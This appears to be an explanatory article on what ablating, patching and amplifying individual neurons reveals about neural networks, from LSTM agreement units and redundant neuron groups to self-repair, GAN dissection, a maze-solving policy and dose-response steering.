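Accuracy falls to about chance only when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. The way an LSTM cell works explains this. At each word, the cell updates its stored value $C$ by the rule

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t,$$

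where $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. Each number unit stores the number of the subject when it appears. After that, $f_t$ stays close to 1, which keeps the stored value, and $i_t$ stays low, which stops "cars" from overwriting it. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and has exceptionally strong connections that push the gates in these directions.

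The model still handles simple sentences without units 776 and 988 because other units also encode grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten that follow the number of the most recent noun. These units favor the right verb form in "the boy greets" but the wrong one in "the boy near the cars greets", where the most recent noun is "cars". Removing all ten lowered accuracy on simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did. The ten units can therefore back up 776 and 988 in simple sentences, but not when a noun of a different number comes between the subject and the verb, which is where 776 and 988 are most needed.

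*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a neuron in Gemma, Google's open transformer model, that promotes singular verbs when its activation is negative and plural verbs when it is positive. This neuron contributes more to the choice of verb than any other neuron in its layer. However, this measures what the neuron adds to the output and does not show that the model would fail without it.

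### Groups in which no single neuron is necessary

Testing neurons one at a time can be misleading, because other neurons may compensate for the one removed. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's top choice to continue "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

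To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues silenced all the other MLP neurons in those layers except four that are important on nearly every kind of text. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons active, 4.56 with none of them, and 0.68 with only the strongest. Removing any single neuron, including the strongest, left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the strongest neuron together with one particular partner raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

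A group of neurons can be necessary even when no single member is. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme example of the first kind in two small Llama models. Removing any one, two or three of four critical neurons did mild damage, but removing all four raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

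Removing neurons one at a time, as Morcos and colleagues did, would show almost no effect in such groups. Small effects from removing single neurons are therefore weak evidence that a set of neurons is unimportant.

### Necessary for what, and by which measure

The choice of test sentences can hide a neuron's role as effectively as backups can. Lakretz and colleagues also tried their ablations on a standard collection of natural sentences. Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit, unit 988, had no comparable effect. Someone who used only that collection would have missed the singular unit's role, even though removing it reduces the model to about chance on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets".

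The effect of removing units also varies between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, the researchers removed the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. These units were entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 when they removed random units. The average drop for individual models ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model.

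Even within one model, the neurons that a behaviour needs can change while the behaviour stays much the same. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b, an open transformer. The model had learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but the set of neurons that carried it went on shrinking long afterwards. In the finished model, Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, and defined its necessity as

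$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G},$$

where $G$ is the average logarithm of the odds that the model gives the correct verb form over the wrong one. For sentences like "the key to the cabinet is", ablating the circuit lowered $G$ from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit was 78% necessary. The attention head alone accounted for 67%. On simple sentences with nothing between subject and verb, the whole circuit was 67% necessary.

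These percentages don't measure how often the model gets the verb wrong. A $G$ of 3.48 corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb, and a $G$ of 0.76 to about 2 to 1, so on average the damaged model still prefers the correct form. On simple sentences the odds fall from about 660 to 1 to between 8 and 9 to 1. A researcher who counted only correct answers might conclude that the model hardly needs the circuit for simple sentences, even though two-thirds of its confidence on them depends on the circuit.

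## What an ablation result does and does not show

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with some number, and the choice of number can determine the result. Morcos et al. and Lakretz et al. both used zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily a neutral one. Other methods take the replacement from the model's activations on other inputs.

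### Four ways to replace an activation

| Method | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the behaviour depend on the neuron producing any output? |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a reference set of inputs | Does it depend on how this input's activation differs from the average? |
| Resampling | The neuron's value on another input, picked at random | Does it depend on the activation belonging to this input? |
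| Patching | The neuron's value on an input the researcher chose | Does it depend on what differs between these two inputs? |

Suppose a network answers questions by choosing between two cities, and its margin (the logit of the right city minus the logit of the wrong one) is 4. Neuron A has an activation between 2.4 and 2.6 on every question, with an average of 2.5. Later layers need this steady signal, and each unit of it adds 0.4 to the margin. Neuron B is at +2.5 when the first city is right and at −2.5 when the second is, and its output favours the matching city by 0.4 per unit. On a question where A is at 2.6 and B is at +2.5, the margins come out as follows:

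| Replacement | Margin after replacing A | Margin after replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Zero | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| The neuron's mean | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| Its value on a question with the other answer (2.4 for A, −2.5 for B) | 3.92 | 2.00 |

The two neurons look equally important under zero ablation, but mean ablation shows that only B carries information about which city is right. The network still needs A, so whether A is "vital" or "irrelevant" depends on whether the question is what the network needs or which neurons carry that information.

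The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated grammar-selective units by setting their activations to zero, then repeated the ablations using mean activations instead. In five of their seven models, mean activations are close to zero, and the two methods gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose mean activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Averaged over the models, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 5.9 points more than ablating random units under zero ablation, but by 2.1 points more under mean ablation.

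*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an extreme version of neuron A in two LLaMA-2 models, where some entries in the residual stream are very large but vary little relative to their size. Setting these entries to zero increased perplexity enormously, while zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized entries did no harm. The paper compares the very large entries to biases, which are constants that a network adds regardless of the input.

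### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that behave like neuron A. In Study 1, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz searched two layers for neurons whose removal lowered the margin between the right letter and the wrong one, and picked 12. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

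Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the group. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted a subset's effect almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.99), and the pattern held when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%. Many researchers would accept this as evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

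But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The neurons' activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything specific to a question.

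These neurons may still carry information. Every question in the study had the same format and subject, so a neuron that stays at 2.5 whenever the model chooses between two letters, and at zero in ordinary prose, would look constant. If the average were taken over ordinary prose instead, the replacement value would be near zero and the neuron would seem important again. A result from mean ablation or resampling therefore depends on which inputs supplied the replacement values.

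### From Scar to Simba

In Study 2, Yavuz used questions whose likely wrong answer reveals something about the model's reasoning. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify the main character, Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge, and then the killer, Scar. Cammarata had reported in an essay that removing 18 neurons from the much larger Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a similar riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons have to be removed to cause such a change.

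Yavuz wrote 20 of these two-step chains and kept those that each model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. For each chain, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and patched them with their activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer "flips" in the table when the bridge's first token scores higher than the correct answer's first token.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
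|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Model's written answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons that flip an answer, range over chains | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped chains where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

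These neurons pass the test that those in Study 1 failed, because their effect is mostly specific to their own chain. Patching lowered the margin by a median of 152% to 189% of its original size on that chain, depending on the model, and by 9% to 18% on other chains. But it also lowered the margin by 85% to 92% when Yavuz took the replacement values from a two-step question about an unrelated chain, so about half of the drop is general disruption that doesn't require the bridge. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

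Simple addition of the neurons' effects can produce subsets with no neuron in common, even if the model does not contain two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons moves the margin by 0.5 towards the bridge. If the margin is 1.9, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 5.1, it takes 11 neurons, and any two sets that flip the answer must overlap. Yavuz's data broadly fit this pattern. An additive formula fitted the subsets fairly well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90 in the three models. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

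Both studies are small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and no more than 11 chains from each model. Yavuz drew only one random group per question and chose the 12 candidates largely for their individual effects, a method that could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Neither study tested the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B. The results do show that a group of neurons can change an answer even though most of its members are unnecessary for the change.

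### Why a small effect is hard to interpret

Removing one neuron may change almost nothing because other neurons can perform the same function, as with the six vowel neurons that Shilov and colleagues found. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses logic gates to compare this case with its opposite, in which the behaviour depends on every neuron. Researchers can knock out a neuron by running the network on the normal input but giving the neuron its value from an altered input. They can also do the reverse, running the network on the altered input but restoring the neuron's normal value.

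| Experiment | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knock out one | No effect | Behaviour disappears |
| Restore one | Behaviour returns | No effect |

If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, knocking them out one at a time would miss both. Restoring them one at a time would also miss both if the behaviour needs the two together.

A transformer's later layers can also change how they act after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They compared how much a layer directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit falls when the layer's output is resampled. If a layer adds 2 points but the logit falls by only 0.6, later layers have made up 1.4 points, or 70% of the loss.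 They found about this share in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

Two changes accounted for the recovery. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, which McGrath and colleagues named after the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, also did so less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may be better protected against ablation.

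Those experiments removed whole layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. They traced some of the recovery to individual neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. The neurons that do this vary with the prompt.

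Possibly 30% of the recovery came from the final normalisation step, which involves no backup component. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the outputs of the remaining components are scaled up. Rushing and Nanda also found that recovery was incomplete and erratic. The model might compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and not at all on the next.

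Backups can be undetectable by any test of one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on everything measurable about it in the intact network: its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it.

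They therefore score each component $u$ by how much its importance grows after the researcher removes a main set $S$:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ once } S \text{ is gone} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

### Are the backups already active?

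"Self-repair" suggests that a component detects damage and steps in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is ordinary behaviour that an ablation reveals. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then moved the activations of these core neurons by steps and measured how much another component, further along, contributed to the verdict at each step:

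$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neuron has its normal activation, 0 when it is halfway between its values for the true and the false version of the statement, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite version. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the later component responds to the core neuron, and "own" is the part of the later component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neuron.

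Suppose a later neuron has own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −1.5. Its contribution changes linearly with $\lambda$. In the intact model it is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which counts against the verdict. It rises to +0.5 at $\lambda$ = 0 and +2.0 at $\lambda$ = −1. A researcher who compared only the intact model with one ablation would think the neuron had switched on to compensate for the ablation. The contribution of a true backup would stay flat until the core signal was lost and then rise.

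Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those counteracted the core neurons. Lines fitted to the results at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at values in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "false", and they tested only one task, so the counts may not hold for neurons in general.

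In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream in intact models, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer partly reversed the output of the one before it, and it corrected more when the previous layer wrote more. Removing a layer's output should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which reduces the apparent loss.

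Gong and colleagues call the GPT-2 backups dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues found that seven heads in the same circuit already oppose the main ones in the intact model. In either case, the measured effect of removing one component understates what that component does. The size of this error may depend on the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) pruned half of the eligible attention heads, including many of those most important for retrieval, and found that later components still repaired some of the loss, but less of it in larger models.

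### Activations that never occur in normal use

An ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance, because the replacement value can do harm of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which is the loss of the information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing occurs either because later layers respond as they would to some other input, or because the replacement value and the network's other activations form a combination that never occurred in training.

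Neuron A from the worked example shows how large the second problem can be. Its normal values lie within 0.1 of 2.5, so zero is at least 25 times as far from 2.5 as any normal value is. Using the mean can cause the same problem. Neuron B's mean is 0, but its value is always +2.5 or −2.5. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument for resampling instead, because zeros and means can both take a model too far from activations that really occur. But a resampled value can also distort what later layers compute, because it comes from a different input.

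Li and Janson propose to use the constant that does the least damage. With $M(X)$ for the model's output on input $X$, $M_a(X)$ for its output with the component's activation fixed at $a$, and $L$ for a measure of how much two outputs differ, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M_a(X), M(X))\big]$$

Replacing a neuron's activation with the best constant does the least average damage of any replacement that ignores the current input. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do better. Resampling picks a constant at random each time, and the average damage over those picks can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. All of these methods delete the same information, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation must be spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later layers.

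Li and Janson tested this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task of supplying the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their argument, most of the damage that the older methods measured on this task came from the replacement value.

For neuron A, the optimal constant would be close to 2.5, and optimal ablation would give the neuron an importance score near zero. That score correctly reflects how little information the neuron carries about the input, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network could do without the neuron's output. Optimal ablation also does not prevent self-repair, since later layers can still adjust to the new value.

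An ablation result is more convincing when different ablation methods produce similar results. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) took the neurons most important for one task and replaced their values with those from a slightly different problem, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. This hurt performance on related tasks much more than on unrelated ones, and mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

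### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. One demonstration used a language model with random weights to process 300 film reviews. Some summary measures of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

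Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. They think causal methods have a deeper problem, which they call overdetermination: a large network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so an intervention can support incompatible explanations equally well. They cite exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of one behaviour, including in random networks. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because several can be equally small and accurate.

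Ablation correctly shows that silencing a neuron changes the output, even in a random network, and that some neurons matter more than others. But this isn't enough to show that a neuron has a function, such as representing the sentiment of a review. A researcher can test that claim by repeating the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. If it produces an equally good explanation there, the result from the trained network is not evidence of anything learned. Méloux and colleagues call this test a low bar, since a trained network can pass it and still have several explanations that fit.

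### Controls for a claim about neurons

The most common control is to ablate random neurons. There should be more than one random group, each with as many neurons from each layer as the selected group. The probability that a selected group does more damage than all of 20 random groups by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. A stricter comparison also matches the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and change to the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image network, replaces a block's output with a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to what the block computed. If this does as much damage as the ablation, the damage is due to the size of the change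 and not the lost information.

Yavuz's first group of neurons easily passed the comparison with random neurons, and only replacement values from similar questions revealed the problem with it. Replacement values should come from inputs that differ from the original only in the content being tested. To show that neurons carry the identity of a capital, for example, a researcher should take the values from questions about other capitals in the same format. Values from unrelated text would also change the format and the subject.

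Researchers also need to measure the effect on inputs they didn't use to choose the neurons. Picking the 12 most damaging neurons out of thousands will favour some whose ablation did unusual damage on those inputs by chance. Bau and colleagues kept separate photographs for the ski-resort experiment, and Arora and colleagues chose their circuits' neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. However, testing on held-out inputs can't show what information the neurons carry. Ablating Yavuz's first group, for example, did almost as much damage on new questions as on the old ones.

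Finally, to show that a behaviour needs a whole group of neurons, researchers have to test parts of the group. Removing each neuron in turn from an otherwise intact network is not enough, because backups can hide a neuron's effect. Researchers should also remove neurons together and repeat the single tests after removing the main group. Yavuz recommends reporting how many neurons are enough to change the answer and how large the margin was to begin with. Researchers can test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons, but a group of 30 has more than a billion, so for larger groups they have to test a sample.

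## What changes when a neuron is switched on or amplified

A neuron is sufficient for a behaviour if forcing its activation to some value produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent. As the comparison with logic gates showed, a neuron can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the network, which is still active and can strengthen or cancel the forced neuron's effect.

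### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded every unit's state at the end of each review, and trained a simple classifier on those states to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One unit had an unusually large weight in the classifier.

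A single threshold on this unit classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for the classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit's value holds almost all the information the network retains about sentiment.

They then had the network write reviews with the unit held at +1 or −1 throughout. At +1 it praised hammocks and trousers. At −1 one sample was a complaint about a blank package and "a waste of time and money". The paper includes five samples for each setting, and three of the five written at −1 open with praise, such as "Great little item". This may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Ten samples are enough to show that the unit can shift the tone, but too few to show how reliably it does so.

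Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the unit using the released network. They trained new classifiers with and without it, on their own splits of four sets of reviews:

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
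| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Using it alone lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on IMDB but by about 3 points on the other three datasets. On the Stanford reviews, that drop means nearly 40% more mistakes, so the conclusion that this neuron's value contains almost all the sentiment information fits IMDB best. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. The comparison favours the classifiers because they had more units, but it shows that information about sentiment is spread widely through the network.

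The neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying reviews, but not at all necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, but they did not silence the neuron while the network was generating text. So we don't know from their result whether the network could write an angry review without it.

They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford review cut the accuracy of the all-units classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%. The network's final state evidently depends heavily on the last thing it read. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is narrower than the sentiment of the whole review. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* finds that later language models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction in activation space,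 which need not line up with any one neuron.

### Trees and doors in generated pictures

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its units fire before the picture exists, so a unit associated with trees may help cause a tree to appear, whereas a tree unit in an image classifier fires because the picture already contains a tree.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tested this by forcing sets of units off and on. "Off" means zero. "On" means the unit's average activation at places where the generator does draw the object, which keeps each unit at a value it normally takes. They defined the average causal effect of a set of units on an object as

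$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{off}})],$$

where $s(x)$ records whether a segmentation model finds the object at a given place in picture $x$, and the average runs over pictures and places. Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so they usually worked with sets of 20 out of 512.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues took a generator trained on photographs of churches and silenced the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed as they were. Where a tree had covered part of a church, walls and windows appeared in its place. The generator had apparently computed details of the building that the tree then hid.

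The trees did not all disappear, so the 20 units are only partly necessary. How much an ablation removes depends on the object and the scene. In the 2018 experiments, silencing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove from scenes that nearly always contain them.

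To test whether activating door units is enough to produce a door, the 2020 study set 20 of these units to a high activation at one position at a time. This usually produced a door when the position was on a building, and the door's size and style suited the surrounding wall. Doors were especially easy to add over an existing window. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

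So the door units make a door more likely, rather than each adding a fixed patch of door-coloured pixels. Other units determine whether a door appears and what it looks like. Bau and colleagues traced the intervention through the later layers in 2018 and found that it changed activations much more near a building than near trees or sky. Near trees or sky, the effect of the door units therefore fades before the final picture. The generator may have learned to suppress misplaced doors in particular, or the units for sky and leaves, which are still active there, may outweigh the door units. The 2018 paper lists the mechanism as an open question.

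In a network that generates images of kitchens, unit 314 activates more strongly when the image will contain a large window, and thresholding its activation predicts this with 78.2% accuracy. But the network also produces large windows when the unit is inactive, presumably through other units.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes walked to the top-right corner instead. In mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

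About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of activations. The researchers looked at these maps and found 11 channels with positive activations where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

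Mini and colleagues tried to redirect the agent by choosing a target square and setting the matching activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze. This changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The agent often walked to the target and ignored the real cheese.

To measure the effect over many mazes, they removed the cheese and computed how likely the modified agent was to take the direct path to each possible target:

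$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$ of a path with $t$ steps, so $P$ is a typical probability per step. In 13 × 13 mazes, changing channel 55 alone gave an average $P$ of 0.647, and changing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are not success rates. If $P$ is 0.647 on a ten-step path, the agent makes all ten correct moves only about 1% of the time, although it may still arrive after a detour.

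Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked worst in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. The agent's tendency to head for that corner still competes with the false signal, much as it competes with real cheese.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that sufficiency and necessity do not always go together. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the whole layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent towards that corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

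### Scaling, setting and adding

Researchers can switch a neuron on by multiplying its activation, setting it to a fixed value or adding a constant to it. These methods differ in their effects if, for example, the weather neuron from the toy model has an activation of 0 after "two plus two makes".

| Text | Normal | Doubled | Set to +5.28 | With 5.28 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy, weather word due | +5.28 | +10.56 | +5.28 | +10.56 |
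| Cheerful, weather word due | −5.28 | −10.56 | +5.28 | 0 |
| "Two plus two makes" | 0 | 0 | +5.28 | +5.28 |

Doubling a neuron's activation strengthens its existing effect, so "sun" becomes even more likely in the cheerful sentence. It has no effect when the activation is zero. Setting the activation to a fixed value removes the differences between inputs, while adding a constant keeps those differences and shifts the activation in the same direction for every input.

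*Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) multiplies the activations of task-related neurons by 1.5 to 3 and notes that amplification cannot give a model a representation it lacks. That may be why, in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), amplifying neurons specific to a language seldom raised average accuracy in that language by more than a point.

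### How hard to push

A small change in a neuron's activation may shift the model's logits without changing its answer. In the cheerful sentence from the toy model, "sun" leads "rain" by 2 points, and each unit of added activation reduces that lead by 1. Raising the activation from −5.28 to −3.38 cuts the lead to 0.1, so the model still predicts "sun". Raising it slightly further makes the model predict "rain". Someone who recorded only the answer would see a sudden switch and miss the steady change in the logits.

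Setting a neuron to a very high activation can produce effects that never occur in normal use. After "two plus two makes", "four" leads "rain" by 16 points, a gap far too large for the weather neuron to close at its usual activations. Setting the neuron to +60 raises "rain" by 30 points, so the model completes the sentence with "rain". The result gives some information about the neuron's output vector but none about how the model does arithmetic.

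The same number can also be a small push for one neuron and a huge one for another, because output vectors differ in length. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, therefore measures the dose relative to the residual stream. If $r$ is the residual stream, $v$ the neuron's output vector and $t$ the amount added to its activation, the relative dose is

$$g = \frac{t\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

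Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. What matters is how far the push turns the stream towards $v$. For most neurons $v$ starts out nearly at right angles to $r$, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and the cosine of the angle between the new stream and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

Liu increased the dose for a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B while the model completed sums such as "a+b=". The model kept adding up to a cosine of about 0.3, then switched abruptly to multiplying the two numbers. The output began to break down at about 0.75, and Liu puts collapse near 0.84. In terms of $g$, the switch comes when the added vector is about a third as long as the residual stream, and collapse comes when it is about one and a half times as long. A neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the model from English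 to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested, and such language switches also began near a cosine of 0.3.

In normal use, nearly all the neurons Liu measured contribute close to nothing on this scale, so the switch to multiplication probably needs a far stronger signal than the neuron normally sends. The switch shows that the neuron's output vector can change the operation, but not whether it ever does so in normal use.

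The effects of very small pushes were a poor predictor of the switch. Liu ranked 61 neurons by the gradient, which estimates the effect of an infinitesimal push, and the multiplication neuron came last. Its effect grows with the square of the push's size or faster, so it is negligible for small pushes. Any method that extrapolates from tiny changes will miss a large effect of this kind.

Any neuron, on the other hand, can make the text collapse if it is pushed hard enough. Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of eight models, and in seven of them the text degenerated at an average $g$ between 1.37 and 1.79. In Gemma-3-4B, the average was only 0.31. A researcher who tests one fixed strength might wrongly conclude that a neuron controls nothing, because the strength was too low for the neuron to start working or so high that pushing any neuron would wreck the text.

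A dose-response curve avoids this by plotting the effect over a range of doses. It shows where the effect begins, whether it grows gradually or abruptly, and where the output becomes incoherent. Marking the neuron's normal range on the curve also shows whether the effect occurs within that range. Arora and colleagues plotted such a curve for a "say a capital" neuron by scaling its activation from zero to twice the normal level.

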